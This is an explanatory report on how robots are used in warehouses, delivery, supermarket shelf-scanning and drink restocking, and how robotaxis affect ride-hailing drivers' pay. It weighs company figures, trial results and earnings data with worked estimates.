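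Software first examined photographs of each bin and sent unsuitable requests to people. It rejected an item if the cameras could not identify it, something blocked it, there was no room to move it or suction would not hold it. With this filter, the robot could not find a safe way to pick the item in less than 20 percent of cases, compared with more than 60 percent without it.

The success rate depends on which requests are counted. The last row assumes that 80 percent of all requests pass the filter, the highest share that Park and colleagues say the system handles.

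| Starting point | Requests | Picked by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tried to pull the item out | 5,157 | 90.9% |
| The warehouse sent the request to the robot | 6,561 | 71.5% |
| All requests, including those sent straight to people | about 8,200 | about 57% |

An engineer can use the 90.9 percent to judge whether the movements work, but a warehouse manager deciding how many pickers to employ needs a figure closer to the 57 percent. Each request that reaches the robot and fails also adds to the traffic, because another robot must carry the whole pod to a human worker.

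The trial was small. One station ran for about six hours each weekday and received just over 12,000 requests in six months, or roughly 15 an hour. Much of that time was spent connecting the robot to the warehouse's software, so its top speed was presumably higher. The results are more than a year and a half old, and AI models have since become much better at controlling robot arms in laboratories. Huxiu reports that Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

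Sparrow, another Amazon robotic arm, does an easier task. In a storage system called Sequoia, mobile robots bring open containers to workers, who take out what customers ordered. Sparrow then combines the leftover items so that full containers go back into storage. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports Amazon's claim that Sequoia stores stock up to 75 percent faster. Workers can also pick between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, without reaching up or squatting.

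Amazon says that its Sparrow robot can handle more than 200 million different products, but this figure does not show how often the robot succeeds. A robot that can handle a product might still drop it one time in ten.

### Packing, sorting and loading

Packing machines work well when orders are alike, but a person still has to decide how to fit a vase and a bag of dog food into one box, or whether the vase needs more padding. Anthropic rated packing as almost entirely feasible for robots, but that does not mean one machine can pack every order.

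Parcels are easier for a robot to sort than the goods inside them, because most have a flat surface and a label. Robin, an arm with suction cups, takes one parcel at a time from a pile and places it on a mobile robot. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 394,000 real picks to predict which grasp was most likely to work. According to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*, the model raised the success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent in a test with about 1.16 million picks for each method. This removed almost a fifth of the failures.

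*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that a newer method had 20 percent fewer failures than an older one across two million picks in test stations. Robin is also in routine use. By 2024 it had made three billion picks and was in dozens of warehouses. Another arm, Cardinal, sorts parcels weighing up to 50 pounds.

Proteus, which Amazon uses at 25 US sites, then takes carts of parcels to the loading area. *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) reports that a new version follows instructions in plain language. BTW Media says this version is still in laboratory trials and that Amazon plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The new version should also work outside the loading area, but somebody still has to load the trailer.

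### The work that remains

Robots have created jobs for people who maintain them. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff than an earlier site. But there are far fewer of these jobs than picking jobs, and they require different skills.

Robots can change a picker's job without eliminating it. They remove the walking but leave the reaching, grasping and scanning. A study in the *ILR Review* found 40 percent fewer serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement, according to Ifeng's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). In Reddit posts the researchers read, workers described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally draining because of the pace. The two kinds of warehouse may differ in other ways,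 such as age and the goods they handle, so the robots may not account for the whole difference in injuries.

Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi (2025), in *Estimating the Task Content of Work*, estimate that 17 percent of US warehouse work, equivalent to about 380,000 full-time jobs, is in the 15 percent of activities most exposed to automation. This is weak evidence that warehouse work is especially exposed, because the share would be 15 percent if workers were spread evenly across activities. The exposure scores also partly measure what journalists write about, because they come from comparing descriptions of activities with news articles about automation.

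### What company figures leave out

Amazon says robots "play a role" in 75 percent of customer orders (Amazon's *Introducing Vulcan*). An order counts even if a robot only brought the shelf and people did everything else.

Company figures also rarely include downtime. When Del Rey visited one of Amazon's newer warehouses for *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (2024), staff were fixing a robotic system that was out of order. One visit isn't enough to tell how common this is, and Amazon does not publish the share of time its robots are working. If a robot stores 224 items an hour but is out of service for a fifth of the shift, it averages about 179 items an hour over the whole shift.

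Another omission is the work of rescuing robots. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon's robotics division, which BTW Media describes, studied fallen products, spills and broken-down robots on the closed floors. Employees may have to stop the robots across a much larger area before they can safely go in, so one dropped bottle can delay many orders. The published version of the project disguises the real rates.

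Early results also come from places that suit the robots. Amazon describes testing a new robot on a small part of the work at a selected warehouse, and extending its use only once it works well there. Amazon designed the Shreveport warehouse around its robots. It aims to cut the cost of serving customers there by 25 percent at peak times, but that may be out of reach in older buildings. Amazon doesn't publish what the robots cost.

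A company can also stop using a robot soon after announcing it. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system of several coordinated robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay.

### A million robots and 1.5 million employees

Amazon's robot fleet has grown quickly while its workforce has hardly changed. The employee figures come from Amazon's annual reports, except the mid-2025 figure, which comes from The Independent. They cover the whole company, including office staff.

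| Date | Robots | Employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 520,000 | 1.54 million | 3.0 |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 1.56 million | 1.6 |

By October 2026 the official count of Amazon's robots was still "more than a million". Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, suggests it could be as high as 1.5 million, but that is a loose guess. The number of robots is also a poor measure of how much work they do, because a robot that carries shelves and an arm that sorts thousands of parcels a day each count as one.

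Amazon shipped about 3,870 packages per employee in 2024, up from 175 a decade earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures in GeekWire's *Amazon’s robot workforce hits 1 million*. GeekWire attributes the rise to automation, but robots can't plausibly explain all of a 22-fold increase when people still pick most of the goods. Over the decade, Amazon also began delivering many parcels that it used to hand to other carriers, and most of its van drivers work for contractors, so they don't count as employees. Amazon had about 670 employees per site, the lowest number in at least 16 years, which may be partly because it opened many small delivery depots.

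### Avoided hiring

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about automation. According to BTW Media, the robotics team expected automation to let Amazon avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033 as its sales grew. Amazon replied that the figures reflected one team's perspective and not its overall hiring strategy.

A robotics team has reason to promise big savings, and its forecast may never become company policy. But Amazon invests in robots partly to need less labour per parcel, so some labour savings are believable even if the forecast is too high.

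Avoided hiring doesn't show up as layoffs because the people affected never had the jobs. The number of workers a warehouse needs is

workers = parcels per day ÷ parcels per worker per day

Suppose a warehouse employs 1,000 people who each handle 100 parcels a day. If orders double, it needs 2,000 people, or only 1,250 if robots also raise output to 160 parcels per person. With the robots, the company lays off nobody and can truthfully say that its workforce grew by a quarter, but it hires 250 people instead of 1,000.

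A company can even shrink its workforce this way. If orders stayed at 100,000, the warehouse with robots would need 625 people. Warehouse jobs have high turnover, so suppose 400 of the original 1,000 workers left within a year. The company would hire 25 replacements instead of 400. The other 375 people would miss out on jobs they would otherwise have had, and most of them would never know it.

For the same reason, continued hiring is weak evidence that robots do not replace workers. In October 2026 Amazon announced its biggest-ever round of Christmas hiring (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*), but it might have needed even more people without its robots. However, the 600,000 figure could overstate the loss, because some of the growth in sales may depend on the cheaper, faster delivery that robots allow.

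### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, which should let it work in places built for people. The best known in logistics is Digit, made by Agility Robotics. Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and reported more than $300 million in committed orders over several years, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). Agility's customers include Amazon, the logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories.

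Orders and trials show that customers are interested in a robot, but not that it does useful work every day. Amazon began a trial of Agility's Digit in 2023, using it to move empty totes. GXO has used Digit under a commercial contract since 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where it lifts totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved 100,000 totes there. Over roughly 370 working days, that is about 270 a day, which a person could presumably move in an hour or two. Agility has not published how many hours Digit worked or how often people had to step in, so its hourly output is unknown.

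Alexander concludes that humanoids are "mostly still performing" and that the automation now changing company payrolls consists of wheeled robots, robotic arms or software. In an AFP interview carried by SpaceDaily in November 2025, Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, called humanoids "technology for technology's sake" and said designers should start with the problem and choose a robot shape to suit it. Digit's task in Georgia supports this view, since a fixed arm or a short conveyor might do the same job. The argument for humanoids is stronger where a company needs one machine to do several jobs in an old building, but no published record shows one doing that routinely.

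Amazon has not ruled out humanoid robots. In April 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the purchase of Fauna Robotics, which develops them, according to Robotics Press' *Amazon*.

### From the depot to the door

Delivery robots have to work outside the controlled floor of a warehouse, and each kind avoids some of the difficulty by doing only part of a courier's job.

Pavement robots are small wheeled boxes that carry food or groceries at about walking pace. The customer comes outside and unlocks the lid, so the robot does not have to climb stairs or find a safe place to leave the order. Starship, one of the largest operators, had reported more than eight million deliveries by 2025. A robot travelling at 4 mph to customers a mile away could make at most 16 round trips in eight hours, while a van driver can deliver well over a hundred parcels in a day. These robots therefore compete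 mainly with people who carry one takeaway meal at a time.

Drones are faster but carry even less. Amazon's current model can lift about five pounds. It needs a clear spot to release the parcel, which rules out most blocks of flats, and it can't fly in bad weather. Accidents can also be serious. In October 2025 two of Amazon's drones hit a crane in Arizona.

Driverless vans can replace more of a delivery driver's work. In China, thousands of small ones carry parcels between sorting centres and neighbourhood depots. The route is fixed and someone is waiting at each end, so the van only has to drive. A courier usually takes the parcels the rest of the way.

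The last few metres to the door remain the hardest part of parcel delivery. Amazon has bought RIVR, which makes robots with wheels on the ends of their legs so they can climb steps to a front door, but there are no published figures on how many parcels these robots deliver.

Richard Liu, the founder and chairman of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, told the APEC China CEO Forum in June 2026 that robots would replace the company's 700,000 delivery workers "sooner or later", according to The Next Web's *JD.com says robots will replace its 700,000 couriers*. He said "there will be no need for delivery workers" but added that the workers should not be left without jobs or income, according to HR Reporter's *JD.com founder says robots could replace all 700,000 delivery workers*.

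Liu's forecast has no date, so nothing that happens in the next few years could prove it wrong. It is notable mainly because heads of large employers rarely say this openly. Liu knows the business well but also has a reason to promote the technology, as the speech included a pledge to open JD.com's AI to international partners. The 700,000 may not all be couriers, since The Standard's *No need for couriers in the future* describes them as blue-collar workers, including other logistics staff.

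JD.com has signed agreements with 120 schools to retrain its workers, partly to maintain and repair robots. Those jobs could employ some of the workers, but not all of them if the robots are to save money. If one technician could look after 20 robots and each robot replaced one courier, replacing 700,000 couriers would create jobs for 35,000 technicians. The other 665,000 couriers would need different work, at JD.com or elsewhere.

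## Robots that scan and stock shop shelves

Shop floors are flat and orderly, like warehouse floors, but customers block the aisles, put tins back in the wrong place and take goods off the shelves all day. Hundreds of supermarkets now use robots to check their shelves. Robots that stock shelves are rarer, and the best-established ones handle only drinks.

### A stocker's job, task by task

The United States had about 2.75 million stockers and order fillers in 2024, based on figures in WorldatWork's *Stockers and Order Fillers*. That total includes people who pick orders in warehouses. My Next Move's *Stockers & Order Fillers*, a US Department of Labor job profile, lists three typical tasks: checking which items need reordering, answering customers' questions, and counting and recording deliveries. The table breaks down a shop stocker's job further.

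| Task | Scanning robot | Drink-stocking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing gaps | Yes | Drinks only |
| Checking prices and positions | Yes | No |
| Fetching stock from the back room | No | No |
| Placing goods on the shelf | No | Drinks only |
| Rotating dates and removing damaged goods | No | Partly, because loading from behind keeps older drinks in front |
| Helping customers | No | No |

Checking a shelf against a plan is cognitive work, although somebody has to walk the aisles to do it. A scanning robot therefore automates part of a manual job, but none of the lifting and carrying.

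### How a scanning robot works

The best-known scanning robot is Tally, which is about six feet tall and made by the Californian company Simbe. The steps below are based on Simbe's launch announcement for Tally 4.0 (Simbe, 2026) and *Exclusive interview with Simbe about the benefits of in-store robotics* (Pickard, 2026).

1. The robot drives along the aisles, with depth cameras to help it find its way.
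2. High-resolution cameras photograph the shelves, including fridges, freezers and stock on the top shelf.
3. Software identifies the products and price labels, using a database of more than 43 million products, price tags and promotions.
4. The software compares what it has identified with the shop's prices and its planogram, the plan of which product goes where. An empty space where the plan has cereal counts as a gap.
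5. Staff receive a list of problems, with the most important first.

The shop can also use the photographs to correct its stock records. If someone steals the last six jars of coffee, the computer still lists six, which retailers call phantom inventory, and it may never order more.

Simbe (2025) reports that in its first ten years Tally operated for 4.7 million hours, took 44.8 billion photographs, and recorded 18 billion price tags and 600 million shelf gaps. That averages about 3,800 price tags and 130 gaps per hour.

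How often a robot can scan a whole shop depends on the shop's size. Simbe's co-founder told Fortune (2015) that Tally could cover a small store in about an hour. Tally 4.0 can run for up to 12 hours, so it could scan a small store many times a day. At the ten-year average scanning rate, a supermarket with 30,000 price tags would take about eight hours, though newer robots may be faster.

### Store numbers and accuracy in 2026

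The American supermarket chain Kroger began testing the Tally robot in late 2024, in 35 stores in Indianapolis and four in Cincinnati, Grocery Dive reports. It was also trying a second robot, apparently from Badger Technologies. By August 2026 Kroger had installed its 500th Tally, but most of its roughly 2,700 supermarkets still had none. Schnucks, a smaller American chain, put Tally in all its stores in 2021. Tesco was running its first trial in Britain in July 2026.

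Simbe has contracts for more than 3,000 Tally robots worldwide (Song, 2026, *AI inventory robot*), though some may not be in shops yet.

The accuracy figures come from Simbe. A manager there told Pickard that the software identifies products and labels with more than 99 percent accuracy and that Tally detects ten times as many missing products as manual checks. The manager also said Tally was 23 percent more accurate than fixed cameras alone and 15 percent more accurate than phones alone, but did not explain how Simbe measured this.

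At 99 percent accuracy, the software would misread 300 of 30,000 labels in each full scan, although many of these errors might not send anyone to the wrong shelf. The tenfold figure could come more from how often the robot scans than from how accurately it detects gaps, because a robot that passes at noon will record gaps that appeared after a person checked at 7 a.m.

Tally finds gaps on shelves but does not fill them. In 43 percent of the gaps it detected, the product was somewhere in the shop but not on its shelf. In the other 57 percent, staff presumably had to wait for a delivery. At one European grocer, which Simbe did not name, staff could fix about 30 percent of gaps within 12 hours.

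### Walmart and Bossa Nova

Walmart worked with Bossa Nova Robotics for five years on the largest early trial of scanning robots, which ended badly for Bossa Nova. The robots drove around the shop looking for missing products and wrong prices. When Fortune (2018) described the project at an early stage, the robots were in 50 stores and Walmart had not disclosed whether they saved money. Bossa Nova had put a screen and lights on the robot's small body to draw attention away from its two-metre sensor tower, and found that customers didn't notice its height.

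In January 2020 Walmart announced that it would add shelf-scanning robots to another 650 stores, for a total of 1,000 (Molthe, 2020, *Walmart drop robot plans*). By November it had ended the contract. Chain Store Age's *Walmart decides against using robots for shelf scanning* reports that Walmart then had about 500 of the robots in use and more than 4,700 stores.

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that Walmart had found other and sometimes simpler solutions, according to NACS's summary, *Walmart Ditches Robots in Favor of People* (2020). Online orders had surged during the pandemic, so more employees were already walking the aisles to collect goods, and they could check the shelves as they went. The head of Walmart's US business had also expressed misgivings.

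This is weak evidence that the robots scanned badly. An employee who is already in front of the shelf can report a gap in seconds, so the robots had to compete with checks that cost Walmart very little. The Robot Report argued at the time that Walmart's reasoning might hold only during the unusual rush of online orders. Bossa Nova's chief executive told Fierce Electronics (*Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*) that the company's software worked as well with fixed cameras as on robots, which suggests that a retailer could use the AI without the robots.

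### What retailers have tried since

Walmart returned to robotic scanning within two years at Sam's Club, its chain of membership warehouse stores. Sam's Club already had almost 600 self-driving floor scrubbers. Between January and October 2022 it fitted them with scanning towers from Brain Corp, a robotics software company, according to Walmart's *Sam’s Club Finalizes National Deployment of ‘Inventory Scan’* (2022). The towers were designed to check where products are, how much is on the shelf and whether prices are right.

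Using floor-cleaning robots to scan shelves probably made scanning cheaper, because Sam's Club had already paid for machines that drive down every aisle. The drawback is that the robots scan when the floor needs cleaning, which may be at night, before customers have emptied the shelves.

Fixed cameras can watch a shelf all day without blocking an aisle, but each one sees only a small area, so a supermarket needs many to cover the whole store. A shop might use them only for products that sell out quickly. Simbe now sells fixed sensors too.

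Shops can also use AI to check shelves without a robot. In July 2026 the grocery delivery company Instacart bought Arpalus, whose app lets workers record stock levels by pointing a smartphone at the shelf (Silverstein, 2026, *Instacart acquires shelf-scanning technology startup*). Workers still walk the aisles, as they did in Walmart's stores in 2020, but AI recognises what is on the shelves.

Electronic price tags remove another part of the job, because the shop can change prices from a computer. Walmart planned to have them in 2,300 stores by 2026, according to KEYT. The tags still need checking, since one may not be linked to the right product. Simbe says scanning reduced unlinked tags at one European retailer by 45 percent.

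### Does scanning reduce staff hours?

Estimates of how long staff spend checking shelves vary with the size of the shop. Simbe's co-founder told Fortune in 2015 that it took about 25 hours a week in a small store and 200 to 300 in a very large one. When the Utah grocer Harmons put Tally in 17 stores, Simbe (2025) said that manually checking and scanning missing products took up to 30 hours. Two weeks later the company said that Tally saved store staff more than 50 hours a week. The 50-hour figure may include price checks or come from bigger stores. If staff cost $20 an hour, saving 50 hours a week would cover the cost of a robot at $52,000 a year.

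A robot that finds more gaps also creates work. Suppose a shop's stockers work 100 hours a week in total: 15 hours checking shelves, 20 filling the gaps that those checks reveal, and 65 on everything else, including deliveries and customers. A robot takes over all the checking, and staff fill a proportion *k* more gaps than before. Then

total hours = 100 − 15 + 20 × k

| Extra gaps filled | Total hours per week |
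|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| 25% | 90 |
| 50% | 95 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 100% | 105 |

The hours saved on checking disappear once staff fill 75 percent more gaps. The number of gaps detected is a poor guide to how much work staff will do, because they can't fill a gap if the product isn't in the building, and they would have filled many other gaps anyway a few hours later during normal restocking. If they did fill ten times as many gaps, matching Simbe's tenfold figure for detection, the total would be 265 hours, which no shop would pay for.

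Over a longer period, the time spent placing goods depends mostly on sales, because staff shelve each item once, whether they notice the gap early or late. If fuller shelves raised sales by 2 percent, and placing goods of all kinds took 60 of the 100 hours, the extra sales would add only about 1.2 hours. More frequent trips to the back room would also add some time. The total is therefore likely to be nearer 85 hours than 105.

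The store's management then decides how to use the saved time. B&R Stores, a grocer in Nebraska, says its employees will spend it serving customers and keeping shelves full, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *US grocery retailer B&R Stores introduces Simbe’s Tally inventory robot*. The United Food and Commercial Workers, the main union for US grocery staff, fears that stores will cut hours and put workers' benefits at risk, Song reports. Simbe's figure of 50 hours doesn't show which will happen, because it measures the time freed from one task, and the store could cut those hours or use them elsewhere.

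In October 2026, Kroger said it would lay off 3,000 corporate employees over three years as it used more AI, according to KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026). This only weakly supports the view that AI displaces office workers first, because a company can cut shop workers' weekly hours without announcing a layoff.

### Robots that fill drink shelves

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes the best-documented robot that stocks shop shelves. The robot is an arm that moves along a track behind the fridges in Japanese convenience stores, taking bottles and cans from a storage rack and putting them on the display shelves. The job suits a robot because customers don't enter the space and drinks come in a few rigid shapes, whereas a rice ball or a bag of crisps is easy to crush.

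According to The Robot Report, the software first records the layout of the shelves with a camera scan. Depth and colour sensors detect when a drink is running low. The software then ranks what to restock by how empty each shelf is and by past sales. On a hot afternoon, for example, it might refill a fast-selling tea before a slow-selling juice with fewer bottles left.

In 2022 the robot could place up to 1,000 drinks a day. That equals the average daily sales of a FamilyMart store, according to ERPECNews Live's *Robots hired to stock shelves in Japan’s stores short of staff*. The maximum is now 1,800, or one drink every 48 seconds around the clock, according to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026). A person works much faster, but the robot is fast enough if it keeps up with sales.

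Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, raises the more serious objection that someone may still have to fill the rack the robot draws from. Shop staff filled it in 2022. If they still do, the robot takes over arranging drinks by type on a cold shelf, but people still carry the drinks in from the delivery.

FamilyMart will offer the current model, TX Ghost, to stores across Japan from January 2027, and each store can choose whether to take it. Telexistence (2026) says that the robot and a "smart shelf" together cut drink restocking work by about 70 percent per store per day. That figure doesn't separate the robot's effect from the shelf's. An early estimate was that each robot would replace up to three hours of work a day. If drink restocking takes three hours a day, a 70 percent cut saves about 2.1 hours, or about 4 percent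 of all staff hours in a shop with two people on duty around the clock.

### Operators in Manila

When a bottle falls over or the robot puts one in the wrong place, a remote operator takes control with a virtual-reality headset and joysticks. In 2022 NVIDIA, which supplies computing technology for the robots, said they restocked drinks without help more than 98 percent of the time. A later report by the news site Rest of World, summarised in Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, puts the intervention rate at about 4 percent. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't show that the robots got worse.

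About 60 people in Manila monitor the robots for Astro Robotics, a staffing company, and earn $250 to $315 a month. The robots are in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores, according to an extract in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

If each operator works 40 hours a week, 60 operators supply 2,400 hours, or about 8 hours a week for each of 300 stores. If the robot saves 2.1 hours of shop work a day, it saves about 15 a week. The operators in Manila would then work more than half as many hours as the robot saves in the shop, for wages of only about $50 to $63 a month per store. The figures come from different years, so the true share could be quite different.

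The estimate also casts doubt on the claim in Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* that one operator supervises up to 50 robots. If each robot needed help 4 percent of the time, two of the 50 would need it at any moment, on average. With 60 operators covering all hours of the week, about 14 would be on duty at once, or one for every 21 robots. The figures could still be consistent if the 4 percent is a share of attempts instead of time, or if one person watches 50 robots only when shops are quiet.

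Stocking a shelf used to require a person in the building, so an employer couldn't move the work to a country with lower wages, as it could with a call centre. Remotely controlled robots make that possible, even where AI can't do the whole task. In Japan the effect on local workers may be small for now, because convenience stores struggle to find staff.

The operators' jobs may not last either, because their work helps to train the software. Telexistence (2025) is working with Physical Intelligence, which developed the π models tested in laboratories and homes, to train AI on recordings of operators dealing with problems such as bottles that roll over inside the shelf. The companies want the robot to recover without help.

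### Beyond bottles and cans

Robots that stock a wider range of goods are still mostly at the demonstration stage. In November 2026 the Shanghai company Agibot livestreamed six robots working in a convenience store for 24 hours, doing jobs ranging from stocking shelves to preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026). A full day is a harder test than a short video, but it is too short to show whether the robots would be reliable in daily use.

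Telexistence and Seven-Eleven Japan plan to put a humanoid robot called Astra, unrelated to OpenAI's model, into shops in 2029. The partnership's first goal is to identify which tasks are suitable for it. Seven-Eleven has more than 20,000 stores, which could supply a lot of training data, including on the soft and oddly shaped goods that the drink robots don't handle.

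## What has happened to pay and employment

Robotaxis and warehouse robots already do work that people used to do. To find out whether workers have lost pay or jobs as a result, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the machines, which is difficult. The best data are on ride-hailing drivers, who compete with robotaxis for the same passengers and whose phones record every trip.

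### Drivers in five robotaxi cities

Gridwise makes an app that tracks drivers' earnings from Uber, Lyft and other services. Gridwise (2026) used the app's records to compare human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with drivers nationwide. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in the five cities made 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, while drivers nationwide made 2.6 percent fewer. Hourly pay, before expenses and without tips, rose by about 1.8 percent nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* reports that hourly pay fell by 3.7 percent in Los Angeles, 1.7 percent in San Francisco and 0.4 percent in Phoenix, but did not fall in Atlanta or Austin.

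Gridwise's earlier comparison, *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025), covers the year to July 2025. The last column below is a rough estimate of the change in hours worked, based on the changes in monthly and hourly pay.

| Area | Waymo's launch or expansion | Trips per hour | Hourly pay | Monthly pay | Implied hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | +0.9% | −3.8% | −9.0% | −5% |
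| San Francisco | June 2024 | −5.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% | +16% |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | −9.9% | −4.7% | −18.4% | −14% |
| Austin | March 2025 | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% | −2% |
| Nationwide | – | −2.7% | +1.0% | +8.0% | +7% |

Monthly pay fell most in Los Angeles, and about three-quarters of that fall seems to come from shorter hours rather than lower hourly pay. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reported for the local news site LAist that a newer Gridwise analysis also found Los Angeles drivers working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Drivers may have cut their hours because they were tired of waiting for passengers, or because they had found better work. Only the first would be a loss caused by competition, and we can't tell from earnings data which happened.

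In San Francisco, the typical driver earned less per hour but more per month, apparently by working more hours. In Los Angeles, monthly pay fell more sharply than hourly pay. Monthly pay alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of the change in hourly pay in both cities.

### What a gap of 2.8 points can show

The simplest way to estimate the effect of robotaxis from these figures is to subtract the national change from the change in the robotaxi cities:

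effect = (change in robotaxi cities) − (change nationwide) = −5.32 − (−2.56) = −2.76 points

For a driver who makes 80 trips a week, that is about two trips. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected the whole country equally, but it is reliable only if drivers in the five cities would otherwise have followed the national trend.

There are good reasons to doubt that, without robotaxis, pay in the cities that have them would have moved like pay elsewhere. Gridwise itself lists promotions, tourism, weather, local events and changes in the apps' rules as other influences on pay. Los Angeles had destructive wildfires in January 2025 and large immigration raids that summer, and either could have kept people at home. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) reports that in February 2024 Lyft began guaranteeing drivers a minimum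 share of what passengers pay. The guarantee started in major markets, so it might have affected pay in large cities differently from pay elsewhere. Gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, but robotaxis served only a few of those areas that year.

The differences between cities also fit poorly with robotaxis being the main cause, since losses should then be largest where robotaxis are most common. Trips per hour fell about twice as much in Los Angeles as in San Francisco, which has more Waymo cars and far fewer people. The falls in hourly pay also got smaller between July and the end of 2025, although Waymo quadrupled its trips that year, according to Quartz. This is not decisive, because each figure is a change over 12 months, and a small fall can add to an earlier large one.

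On the other hand, robotaxis are now common enough to be a plausible cause of the 2.8-point gap. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5 percent of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, while about 28 percent had used one with a driver. If the two groups rode equally often, driverless cars would provide about 15 percent of the rides. But the comparison that produced the gap cannot show that robotaxis caused it. A much more convincing test would compare drivers who work just inside Waymo's service area with those just outside it, before and after the service opened.

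Some Austin drivers said their income fell by 30 to 40 percent when the city had only about 100 Waymo cars, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. That is far more than the 7 percent fall Gridwise reported in the typical Austin driver's monthly pay. Both could be true, since a few drivers may have depended on the downtown trips that Waymo took, but people who have lost a third of their income are also the most likely to speak up.

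The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's service began there in June 2025. The union has no aggregated data and relies mainly on anecdotes and screenshots that members share on WhatsApp, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Liza Ramsey of the union acknowledged that fuel, insurance and repair costs could also be factors. The union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, which suggests that it expects some displacement, but the offer doesn't show how much.

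### Lower fees and bigger bonuses

Gridwise's newest figures, in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, are better for drivers. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of the fare that platforms such as Uber and Lyft kept fell by 17.6 percent in the five robotaxi cities but rose by 6.9 percent in the rest of the country. Average bonuses in the robotaxi cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, although another type of incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

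The change was largest in San Francisco. The typical passenger still paid $16.95, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. If the whole $1.46 difference went to the driver, someone who made 80 trips a week would earn about $117 more each week.

Competition from Waymo could explain this. A platform that can't raise fares without losing passengers may have to take a smaller share to keep its drivers. Gridwise notes that a California law also reduced the uninsured-motorist cover that Uber must carry, from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash. That could have allowed the platforms to charge less. But the law also applies in Los Angeles, where the platforms' share fell by only 3.3 percent, compared with 46.3 percent in San Francisco, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for San Francisco's fall.

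Higher quarterly earnings don't prove that robotaxis helped drivers. Earnings may have risen because drivers worked longer hours, as seems to have happened in San Francisco a year earlier. The figure also covers only people who were still driving, so the average would rise if the lowest earners quit, even if nobody else earned more. Gridwise says its analysis cannot separate the effect of driverless cars from other market factors, a limitation that applies to its favorable findings as well as its unfavorable ones.

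### Do driverless cars bring in more riders?

Uber and Lyft argue that driverless cars enlarge the market, so human drivers need not lose. The number of trips left for each human driver is

trips per driver = M × (1 + g) × (1 − s) ÷ N

where M is the number of trips before robotaxis arrived, g is the growth in the market, s is the robotaxis' share of the larger market, and N is the number of human drivers. If the market grows by 10 percent and robotaxis take 20 percent of it, human drivers are left with 88 percent of the trips they had before (1.1 × 0.8). Growth makes up for the robotaxis only if their share stays below about 9 percent.

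Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that human drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money", Axios reports. He has also said that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers in those cities, partly to protect drivers' earnings. Both statements could be true, and together they describe a form of displacement. If human drivers' trips fell to 88 percent of the old level and the number of drivers fell to 85 percent, each remaining driver would get 3.5 percent more trips, but the people Uber did not recruit would have lost a chance of work. This would also fit Gridwise's finding that hourly pay did not fall in either city. The pay of people who still have the work doesn't reflect this loss, just as it doesn't reflect the loss to warehouse workers whom Amazon never needed to hire.

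Uber has a stake in the answer. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the company expects to invest more than $10 billion in driverless vehicles over the coming years, and that Khosrowshahi wants a "slower" and "more deliberate" rollout to avoid a backlash.

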